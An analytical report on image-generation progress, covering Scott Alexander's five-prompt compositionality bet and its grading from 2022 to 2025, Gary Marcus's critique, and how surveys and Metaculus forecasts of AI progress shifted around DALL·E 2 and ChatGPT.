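This threshold effect is easy to confuse with a true break in trend or with sudden public access. In a true break, the accuracy of each detail also improves faster than before. With sudden public access, scores for the pictures need not change, because people are only now seeing what researchers have had for some time. Telling the three apart requires scores for parts as well as whole pictures, a record of earlier progress, and the date when outsiders could first use the system.

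### 2018

The data support rapid progress in 2018, but only the Inception Score shows a clear break, with BigGAN. That jump is the best candidate for a true break in this period, but most of the acceleration came from the truncation trick, and FID showed little acceleration. Much of the remaining gain came from scale. Public access explains why generated faces reached a wider audience in early 2019, but not why researchers were excited, since they were reacting to the papers. Gradual improvement could plausibly have made faces seem suddenly realistic, because one misplaced eye is enough to reveal a fake portrait, but nobody counted flaws per face over the years.

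### 2022

Progress seemed sudden in 2022 mostly because of public access. FID on COCO had already improved most in 2021, and the public releases of 2022 then let millions of people use good generators within a few months.

It is harder to say whether progress suddenly sped up in 2021, because DALL·E was the first widely known system of its kind and there is no earlier rate to compare with. A better method must account for much of that year's gain, since GLIDE was smaller than DALL·E and took about as much computing to train. Legible text in images is the best case for a threshold effect in 2022, since it appeared between two sizes of Parti with similar overall scores.

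### 2025–26

Public access explains little of the latest gains, because people had already been using good generators for years. In March 2025, OpenAI switched to generating images with GPT-4o. This was a large change of method, but in Artificial Analysis's votes, OpenAI's generators gained points more slowly over that step than over the previous one. GPT Image 2, released in April 2026, is a stronger candidate for a sudden gain, but only Arena's votes show a clear jump.

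Its score on GenOlympiad also rose sharply, but that test counts only pictures that meet every hard requirement, so steady improvement on each requirement could produce a sharp rise. Without separate scores for each requirement, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from this all-or-nothing scoring.

The cause of these models' gains is equally uncertain because OpenAI is secretive about them. But in one experiment, having a language model rewrite the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's GenOlympiad score by 18 points, more than the entire improvement from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5. Some of the recent progress in image generation may therefore come from better language models.

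## A three-year bet on difficult prompts

In June 2022, two months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that within three years image generators would handle composition, which means giving each object the right properties and arranging the objects correctly. They chose the prompts, pass mark and deadline in advance but still left plenty of room for argument about the grading.

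### The disagreement and the terms

Alexander had been trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL·E 2. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he recalls asking for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The results ranged from a library with a stained-glass window to a creature half human and half raven. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such mistakes, perhaps after a few months of research.

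Vitor thought that DALL·E 2 muddled its prompts because it had no internal model of the world, and that a true solution would be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

In *My Bet*, Alexander based his confidence on what had happened with language models. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who tested DALL·E 2 with Davis and Aaronson, had published a set of simple prompts that defeated GPT-2. Alexander gave nine of them to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had fixed the published ones by hand. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and thought that in a year or two a DALL·E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same would solve all these problems. He added that this would not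 prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since programmers could repair a simple chatbot one fault at a time without giving it any understanding.

Under the terms, Alexander would pick the best generator available on 1 June 2025 and someone would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. The prompts asked for these scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
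2. In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space who holds a fox with lipstick on
5. As pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern, who had argued that known techniques would fix DALL·E 2's faults, would settle any dispute. The loser would pay $100, according to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later graded some of the pictures, gave the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's figure is more credible because he was a party to the bet and quotes its terms.

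Most of the prompts put something where pictures rarely show it. They include a fox wearing lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail, though pictures usually show lipstick on people and bells on llamas' necks. A generator that draws the most likely arrangement of the objects will therefore fail, as DALL·E 2 did when it put the lipstick on the astronaut.

### Three years of grading

| Date of pictures | Generator | Graded by | Prompts passed, out of 5 |
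|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Parti | Alexander | 2 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen | 0 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Chen | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The user who ran the prompts | 4 |
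| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

Alexander first claimed victory after three months. A Google employee had run the prompts through Imagen and Parti for him, and he judged that Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Imagen did not generate people, so the prompts used robots instead. Vitor later said he had not agreed to this substitution. Parti got two prompts right within the ten-picture limit and a third on the eleventh picture.

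After readers objected to the grading, Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat, but only five accepted the best llama, because the "bell" looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the tail. No rater thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody mentioned a cathedral or a bell on a tail. This check is useful because people who already know the prompt will look for a bell and may see one for that reason.

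When 20 raters compared the two models directly, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E 2 on two, so Alexander's three-to-nothing score had exaggerated the difference. He withdrew his claim.

The next formal grading came in January 2024. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, had five raters judge ten pictures per prompt from each of two newer generators, Midjourney and DALL·E 3. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed, according to *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). Nine of DALL·E 3's ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures passed, but none of its pictures for the other three prompts did.

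But it came very close to winning. In one picture, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a cherry in its mouth or its tongue sticking out. One acceptable picture of the fox would have given Alexander his third prompt. His prediction that a DALL·E 3 would solve all these problems was still clearly wrong, since the llama and raven prompts failed completely.

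Imagen 3 had probably met the terms of the bet by December 2024. A user who ran the prompts, with only four pictures for each, counted four successes. Alexander counted three in Imagen 3's pictures from that month because he could not see lipstick on the fox. Either count was enough to win, but Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet continue.

The final test took place on the agreed date, 1 June 2025. ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator got all five prompts right at the first attempt, in the requested styles. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because of the picture's overall yellow tint. Surge AI's raters might have been stricter about the ball, but Alexander would have won anyway. Vitor conceded, but pointed out that he would have won if the deadline had been two years.

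Alexander wrongly dates the release of GPT-4o's image generator to May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced that the feature was reaching users on 25 March. Alexander may have confused the image generator with the GPT-4o language model, which OpenAI had announced in May 2024 (Willison, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). A model that clearly won the bet was therefore available to the public nearly ten weeks before the deadline.

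### How lenient the rule was

Counting the best of ten pictures helps an unreliable generator a great deal. Suppose each picture has a one-in-ten chance of being right. The chance *s* of at least one success in ten attempts is

*s* = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.651

Alexander needs success on three, four or five prompts, so his chance of winning is

*P*(win) = 10*s*³(1 − *s*)² + 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵ ≈ 0.77

A generator that gets nine pictures in ten wrong would therefore be enough to win the bet about 77 per cent of the time. The table compares the actual rule with a stricter one that allows only one picture per prompt.

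| Pictures that are right | Chance of passing one prompt, best of ten | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one picture per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Vitor noticed this problem soon after making the bet and thought that taking only the best picture was too generous to Alexander, but he did not try to withdraw.

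The calculation assumes that the five prompts are equally hard, but DALL·E 3's results show that they were not. It got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22 per cent. If the prompts had been equally hard, a generator with that success rate would have won the bet more than 99 times in 100. DALL·E 3 lost because nine of its 11 successes came from the cat prompt. The rule let a generator fail often on each prompt but required it to succeed on a range of them, so extra successes with the cat could not make up for failing to put a bell on a tail.

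The rule also obscured how much GPT-4o had improved. The official score rose from two prompts to five, but DALL·E 3 had needed ten attempts per prompt and GPT-4o needed one. Still, a generator that got each picture right 55 per cent of the time would get five in a row right about once in 20 tries, so the result is good evidence that GPT-4o usually got such prompts right, but not that it almost always did. Alexander came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier generators, which had been getting some pictures right by coincidence.

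### Forecasts of a win in 2023

In December 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether any image generator would win the bet to Chen's satisfaction during 2023. The question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), drew forecasts from 85 people, with a community estimate of 90 per cent. Alexander cites 62 per cent from prediction markets, where users trade on the outcomes of events. The January 2024 grading settled the question as "no".

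Both forecasts scored worse than a 50 per cent forecast would have. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train image classifiers, giving "no" a probability of 10 per cent incurs a penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.97 for 38 per cent and 0.69 for 50 per cent.

One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. People who say "90 per cent" should be wrong one time in ten, and this outcome depended on whether two pictures of a fox were good enough. Still, although they were right about the direction, they expected progress a year or so too early. Alexander won, but his hope that the problems would go away in months was also too optimistic. Chen's forecast has held up better. When he announced the failure in January 2024, he was still confident that someone would win the bet by 2025.

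### Marcus's case against reading much into it

Long before anyone won the bet, Marcus objected that success on five prompts could not show that a generator had solved composition in general. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) criticized the September claim on statistical grounds. He argued that five prompts were too few, that ten attempts at each were too many, and that Alexander had tried several generators and then celebrated the best one.

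A generator that is right 5 per cent of the time has a 32 per cent chance of passing. If Alexander tests four such generators and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes rises to 79 per cent.

Marcus also compared a score of three out of five to coin tosses. The comparison is fair for the hat and the lipstick. If a generator ignores grammar and gives the top hat to either the man or the cat at random, the cat will wear it in at least one of ten pictures 99.9 per cent of the time. One of Surge AI's raters saw something like this in DALL·E 2's pictures, where the lipstick was sometimes on the astronaut and sometimes on the fox. The comparison works less well for the bell on the llama's tail, which a generator is unlikely to draw by accident.

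Alexander accepted some of these points about how much one can learn from five examples. He maintained that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough to improve composition. He had said at the time that he was not claiming full mastery.

GPT-4o passed in 2025, and Marcus responded a day later in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL·E 2, but accused him of proving a modest claim about five prompts and then taking credit for a much larger one, that AI had mastered composition.

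One of his reasons was contamination. The five prompts had been public for three years, so examples of them could have entered the training data, and a company can also add training data to fix a known fault. This is possible, but memorised answers to five prompts can't be the whole explanation. By Marcus's own account, GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. ChatGPT also drew a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, a prompt proposed by a reader of Alexander's blog. Both prompts resemble the original five, so these results don't rule out training on similar scenes.

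Marcus's other reason was that failures were still easy to find. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. He found about half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, some in pictures of objects with labelled parts.

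Four failures on such a prompt could be bad luck. Like the café menu with ten prices, it contains about ten details, so a generator that got each one right 90 per cent of the time would still fail all four attempts about 18 per cent of the time. But Marcus reports similar errors in all four pictures, which suggests a lasting weakness with strange bodies and missing parts more than bad luck.

Alexander and Marcus also used opposite standards. Under the bet's rule, a generator can fail nine times in ten and still be likely to win. Marcus's standard makes a generator look bad even if it fails on only 1 per cent of prompts, because someone who tries 100 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure. The systematic composition tests try to measure how often a generator succeeds on a fair sample of prompts, which neither standard does.

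### Alexander's answer and the harder fox

Alexander's victory post had already addressed part of this objection by including a prompt of his own that failed. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick holding a red basketball under one arm and reading a newspaper with a headline about winning the bet, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o could not get it quite right. The raven sat on something like a shoulder, but almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

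Alexander compares image generators' trouble with difficult prompts to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He admits that he can't prove the comparison and that, unlike the person, the generator has the prompt available throughout. He expects systems to overcome this when they can plan, draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue.

This reflects Alexander's broader view that "real understanding" is pattern-matching with deeper patterns, so people and machines differ mostly in degree. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he suggested that people don't have tidy models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that, at their best, approximate them. He had put Marcus's questions for language models to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent, while GPT-3 scored 63.

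Marcus believes the difference is one of kind. Someone who understands how a sentence is built from its parts can apply that knowledge to a scene nobody has drawn, but a system that relies on familiar examples will fail once the scene is strange enough.

These explanations predict different failures. If the limit is something like working memory, generators should have trouble with long prompts but manage short ones, even odd ones. If they depend on familiar scenes, short prompts should also fail when the arrangement is unusual. Some evidence from 2025 favours Marcus. In *Image generation*, Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut, a prompt with two objects and one relation, and all four pictures were wrong. He had used the same example against the first Imagen in 2022. Imagen 4 also came close but failed on a stack of coloured blocks, and it got the time wrong when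 he asked for a watch showing 3:20, whereas watches in advertisements usually show 10:10.

But a different system from the same year did better on some of Marcus's older examples, so the failures don't show a limit for all generators. Alexander's win also doesn't show that size alone was enough. He had predicted a bigger but otherwise similar DALL·E, whereas with GPT-4o, OpenAI moved image generation into a language model and did not say how large it was. His first guess, that a better language model would solve most of the problem, fits the outcome better.

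### Comparable prompts in 2026

By April 2026, a generator could draw a more elaborate version of Marcus's best-known example. Willison (2026) shared a picture that someone had made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 by asking for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The picture showed all three riding what the prompt specified. The generator also added a road sign that the prompt hadn't requested, which read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", and gave the astronaut oddly long, gripping toes.

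That prompt is at least as strange as any of the five in the bet, and it combines three unlikely relations. However, the result is a single picture that someone chose to share, and two of the prompt's ingredients were already famous. People had been testing generators with the horse and the astronaut since 2022, and the pelican on a bicycle is Willison's own long-running test. The combination was much less familiar, so a model could not have drawn it just by memorizing either example.

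In his 2025 reply, Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models, and he invited Alexander to bet on it. A year before that date, the best OpenAI generator tested on GenOlympiad still failed most of the prompts, even after a language model rewrote them. But those prompts are deliberately hard, and Marcus's prediction was about mistakes that are easy to find and that even a teenager could spot.

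## What forecasters and researchers expected

Alexander wrote down his prediction about image generators in June 2022, after he had seen DALL·E 2. Only older predictions can show whether anyone foresaw DALL·E 2 itself. Labour researchers, executives, AI researchers and amateur forecasters made many earlier predictions, but hardly any were about pictures.

### Creative work as a safe haven

In 2013, a year before the first GAN, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Their working paper, *The Future of Employment*, put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation over the next 10 to 20 years. They argued that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task that avoided three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling objects in cluttered places),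 creative intelligence and social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne had identified the bottlenecks from technical literature and a workshop at Oxford. According to Osborne's slides, they then labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and a program used those labels to classify all the occupations by characteristics such as originality and finger dexterity. If the labellers believe that creative jobs are safe, the program will associate originality with low risk. The low risk it gave to creative occupations was therefore partly Frey and Osborne's own judgement, extended to more jobs.

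The British non-profit Nesta applied this approach to creative work in its 2015 report *Creativity vs. Robots*, which concluded that creative jobs would resist automation much better than most others. Fortune (2015) reported that 86 per cent of highly creative jobs in the United States, and 87 per cent in Britain, were at low or no risk. Nesta did warn that jobs considered creative at the time might not be so in the future.

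In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) recalled that they had "firmly believed" creative tasks would remain safe "in the absence of major unforeseen leaps". This condition makes the forecast hard to fault, because any such leap cited against it would also mean the condition was not met.

Sam Altman held a similar view before he ran OpenAI. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quotes him at a 2014 conference, when he was president of the start-up fund Y Combinator. He said a computer doctor would be better with numbers, but that computers were "nowhere near" being good at cases that called for empathy, judgement or creativity. He was describing the systems of the day and gave no date for improvement.

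OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022. Kahn (2022) reported the same day, in *Move over, Photoshop*, that it had revolutionised digital image making. In his launch post, *DALL•E 2*, Altman recalled that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and then "maybe someday" creative work. He thought it now looked likely to happen "in the opposite order". In October 2023 he said that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought.

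Altman did not name anyone who had predicted that order, and he was introducing his own company's product. Frey and Osborne had not predicted it, since they considered unstructured manual work and social skills safe too. AI researchers did not put all creative work last. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 of them in 2016 about when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. The table shows how many years the researchers thought it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of success.

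| Task | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 |
| Compose and produce a US Top 40 song | 11.4 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 |
| Write a novel or story that becomes a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in a leading student mathematics contest | 33.8 |
| Prove new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

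The researchers expected AI to write a hit song at about the same time as a robot could run at champion level, and decades before AI could produce publishable mathematics. They expected their own job to be automated even later, with median estimates between 80 and 124 years depending on where they had studied. People widely believed that creative work would be hard to automate, but fewer agreed that it would be automated last.

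Image generators clearly weakened that belief, but they did not settle Frey and Osborne's prediction, which was about jobs. An art director also has to decide what a picture is for and persuade a client to accept it. In 2023 Frey and Osborne still thought AI was unlikely to replace human creativity completely. They argued that it recombines existing work, and asked what prompt could have led to Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal bought from a plumbing supplier and exhibited as sculpture. Most commercial illustration has to meet a much lower standard. Their original argument also gave a reason to expect image generators. They had written that enough data would make almost any task outside the bottlenecks automatable, and hundreds of millions of captioned pictures later made it largely possible to automate image-making, even though it fell within one of those bottlenecks.

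### Four surveys without a picture task

Researchers repeated the 2016 survey, with changes, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. None of the four versions included a question about making a picture from a written description.

| Survey | Researchers | Task closest to making pictures | Even odds of AI doing all or nearly all human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2061 |
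| 2019 | 296 | None | 2060 |
| 2022 | About 740 | Realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2047 |

For the video task, a system receives a short video of a scene, such as a walk through a house, and has to show the same scene from a substantially different angle. The pictures must be realistic, but the scene already exists, so the task tests an understanding of three-dimensional space more than the ability to invent. In 2016, researchers' median estimate was that systems would be able to do this in 11.6 years, or about 2028.

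Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), summarised the answers differently and gave the date as 2026. For the 2022 survey he gave 2027, so the expected date had become a year later over six years. Both forecasts are hard to score because one of Alexander's tables lists the task as achieved in 2021, while another marks it as still unachieved.

The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), dropped the video task. It kept 18 of the old tasks and added a few, including assembling an IKEA chair and driving a car. The only tasks involving pictures required a system to recognise objects or sort them into groups.

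The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that expectations about creative work may have changed before any prompt-based generator became famous. The forecast date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, which they thought might reflect advances in language models. However, they had about 37 forecasts per task on average, and the change for the novel was not statistically significant. The earlier date also depends on how the 2016 answers are averaged. Zhang and colleagues got 2059, Grace and colleagues got 2049, and Alexander's summary gives 2046.

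For image generation, these surveys can neither confirm nor refute Ngo's claim that most experts failed to predict the pace of progress. The lack of an image-generation task is only weak evidence of what experts thought. The organisers developed the 2016 list through interviews with researchers and included songs and novels, so drawing pictures on request apparently did not stand out as a milestone. They may have considered it too easy, too distant or too hard to assess. The 2022 survey kept the old list, which made comparisons possible, so the omission that year is even weaker evidence. The seven tasks added in 2023 covered programming, research, mathematics and house wiring.

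The record on other tasks is mixed. Alexander judged that the 2016 panel's predictions were too early for six tasks and too late for six. By his count, nine tasks in the 2022 survey had happened sooner than that panel expected and none later, but none could yet have been late because the panel's earliest date was 2024 and he was writing in June 2023. His stronger evidence is that the 2022 panel expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019. Researchers who missed that result might also have missed much of the progress in image generation.

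### Benchmarks in a forecasting tournament

In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered economic figures, numbers of research papers, computing power and benchmark scores, but none of these categories was specific to image generation.

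Prieto checked where each result fell within the range that forecasters had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, about half the results should land above the forecasters' midpoint and half below. Forecasters tended to underestimate test scores, but they overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. Economic figures also came in slightly below the forecasts, though this could be chance.

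Prieto lists performance on text and image tests among the biggest surprises. He does not identify the image tests. They may well have measured recognition, since ImageNet-style contests were much better established than tests of image generation. The tournament therefore supports the general claim that forecasters were too cautious about test scores, but it is not evidence that they underestimated image generators. About 70 per cent of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

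### A forecast about size

One Metaculus question about an image generator asked when reliable reports would appear of a system like DALL·E but "significantly bigger". The question opened on 27 May 2021, nearly five months after OpenAI announced the first DALL·E. It drew 74 forecasters, whose recorded median is 11 December 2024, with half the probability between April 2024 and August 2025 and 12 per cent after March 2026.

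That median may not show what people believed in 2021. Forecasters could revise their answers while the question was open, and the recorded figure is undated. The distribution gives only a 25 per cent chance to the first three years and 50 per cent to the next 16 months. That would be a strange forecast to make in May 2021, but a natural one in late 2023 or early 2024, when the event still had not happened.

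Even a perfect forecast of size would have been a poor guide to the pictures:

| System | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | January 2021 | 12 billion |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 3.5 billion |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | 5.5 billion |
| Parti | June 2022 | 20 billion |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | About 0.9 billion |

Seven months after the question opened, judges clearly preferred GLIDE's images to DALL·E's, although GLIDE was less than a third the size. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which brought image generation to the public, were also smaller than the first DALL·E. A forecaster who correctly expected no giant successor in 2021 could easily have concluded that progress would be slow.

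Parti was 1.7 times as large as DALL·E. If that counts as significantly bigger, the event happened in June 2022, two and a half years before the recorded median. If the threshold is a tenfold increase, Parti falls well short.

It was still sensible to ask about size in 2021, because developers usually published parameter counts and anyone could check the answer. A forecast about quality needs a test that people accept in advance. A question about how often viewers would prefer the best new generator to DALL·E would have been harder to settle, but it would have addressed image quality, which is what changed.

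### The forecast for general AI in April 2022

DALL·E 2 may also have changed what people expected of AI as a whole. The best evidence is another Metaculus question, on when a single system would pass a set of tests of general ability. The system had to interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game, pass for human in conversation and do well on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

In April 2022 the forecast date moved six years earlier, to 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported a date of 2033, down from the 2040s, and called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. It listed DALL·E 2 first among three developments that coincided with the change, along with PaLM (Google's large language model) and Chinchilla (a paper on training language models more efficiently).

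The three arrived too close together for their timing to show which one caused the change, but the content of the tests makes the language models the more likely cause. None of the four tests involves drawing a picture, while better use of language helps directly with the exam, the ambiguous sentences and the conversation. Most forecasters who commented on the change credited PaLM, according to Alexander. One wrote that the paper showed Google could turn money into better AI almost automatically. DALL·E 2 could still have influenced people indirectly, by making them think neural networks in general were more capable than they had assumed.

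The date's earlier movements also suggest that image generation was not the main cause of the April 2022 fall. The date was 2032 in August 2020, after the release of GPT-3, and had risen to 2047 by October 2021. In between, OpenAI announced the first DALL·E, and diffusion models overtook GANs on ImageNet. Forecasters therefore came to expect general AI later while image generation was improving rapidly. The April 2022 fall mostly reversed that change.

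Some of the fall may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. Suppose that all 70 newcomers chose earlier dates than most of the others, that nobody else changed their forecast, and that everyone counted equally. The new median would be about the 177th-earliest forecast. Because 70 of the earlier forecasts would come from newcomers, it would be only the 107th-earliest of the original 284. The median would therefore have moved from the 50th to the 38th percentile of the original group, which could mean a shift of several years when opinions are widely spread. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much of the change came from newcomers.

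Alarm also spread that month on LessWrong, an online forum that many Metaculus forecasters read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had announced there that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Astral Codex Ten raised the concern that an insular community might be following a persuasive person more than new evidence.

Alexander quotes another explanation from Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, who said that striking events prompt people to revisit old forecasts and rethink the arguments. Kokotajlo updated his own forecast on this question that spring for the first time in about two years, and he attributed the change mostly to building better models of the problem. In such a case, DALL·E 2 might prompt a forecaster to revise a date without being the reason for the new one.

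### The shift among researchers after ChatGPT

AI researchers were surveyed in the summer of 2022, between the first excitement over DALL·E 2 and the release of ChatGPT. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had said 2061. The best new image generators had been in the news for months by the time of the 2022 survey, but they had barely affected this date.

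A year later, the forecast date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the time between the surveys as eventful and mentions ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other chatbots, but no image generators, so language models are the more likely cause. However, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 were released to the public around or after the end of the 2022 survey, so some researchers may have first tried a good image generator between the surveys.

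Changes in individual forecasts fit the same explanation, though not conclusively. Grace and colleagues compared answers from people who were asked to name a year for each level of probability, leaving out the most extreme answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% estimate moved about 2 years closer for the new-angle video and 6 years closer for a bestselling novel. If image generation had been the main cause, the video estimate might have moved more than the novel estimate. But the novel estimate started further away, so it had more room to move.

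The larger and broader sample is unlikely to explain the fall. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but participants from the original two held very similar views to the rest. The wording of the question mattered much more. People asked to name a year put a 50% chance 17 years away on average, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The organisers weighted both versions equally in both surveys, so wording alone did not produce the 13-year shift. The gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind, which would make their answers more likely to change after a memorable year.

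Forecasters and researchers also reacted to different events. Alexander found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect on the Metaculus date, which had already moved closer in April 2022. The researchers' date did not change that summer and moved closer only after ChatGPT. Neither pattern is clear evidence that image generation changed the forecasts.

To isolate DALL·E 2's effect on forecasts, someone would have needed to record forecasts from a fixed group, show a randomly chosen half of them its pictures, and ask everyone again before they heard about PaLM. Without such an experiment, people's own explanations are some of the best evidence available, though people can misjudge what persuaded them. Altman cited DALL·E 2 when he revised his view of creative work, and Frey and Osborne cited it alongside GPT-4 and a programming assistant. Alexander reports that between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya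 Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for human-level AI from 2052 to 2040 because language models were better than she had expected, she lowered the bar for what counted, and she corrected her original calculations.
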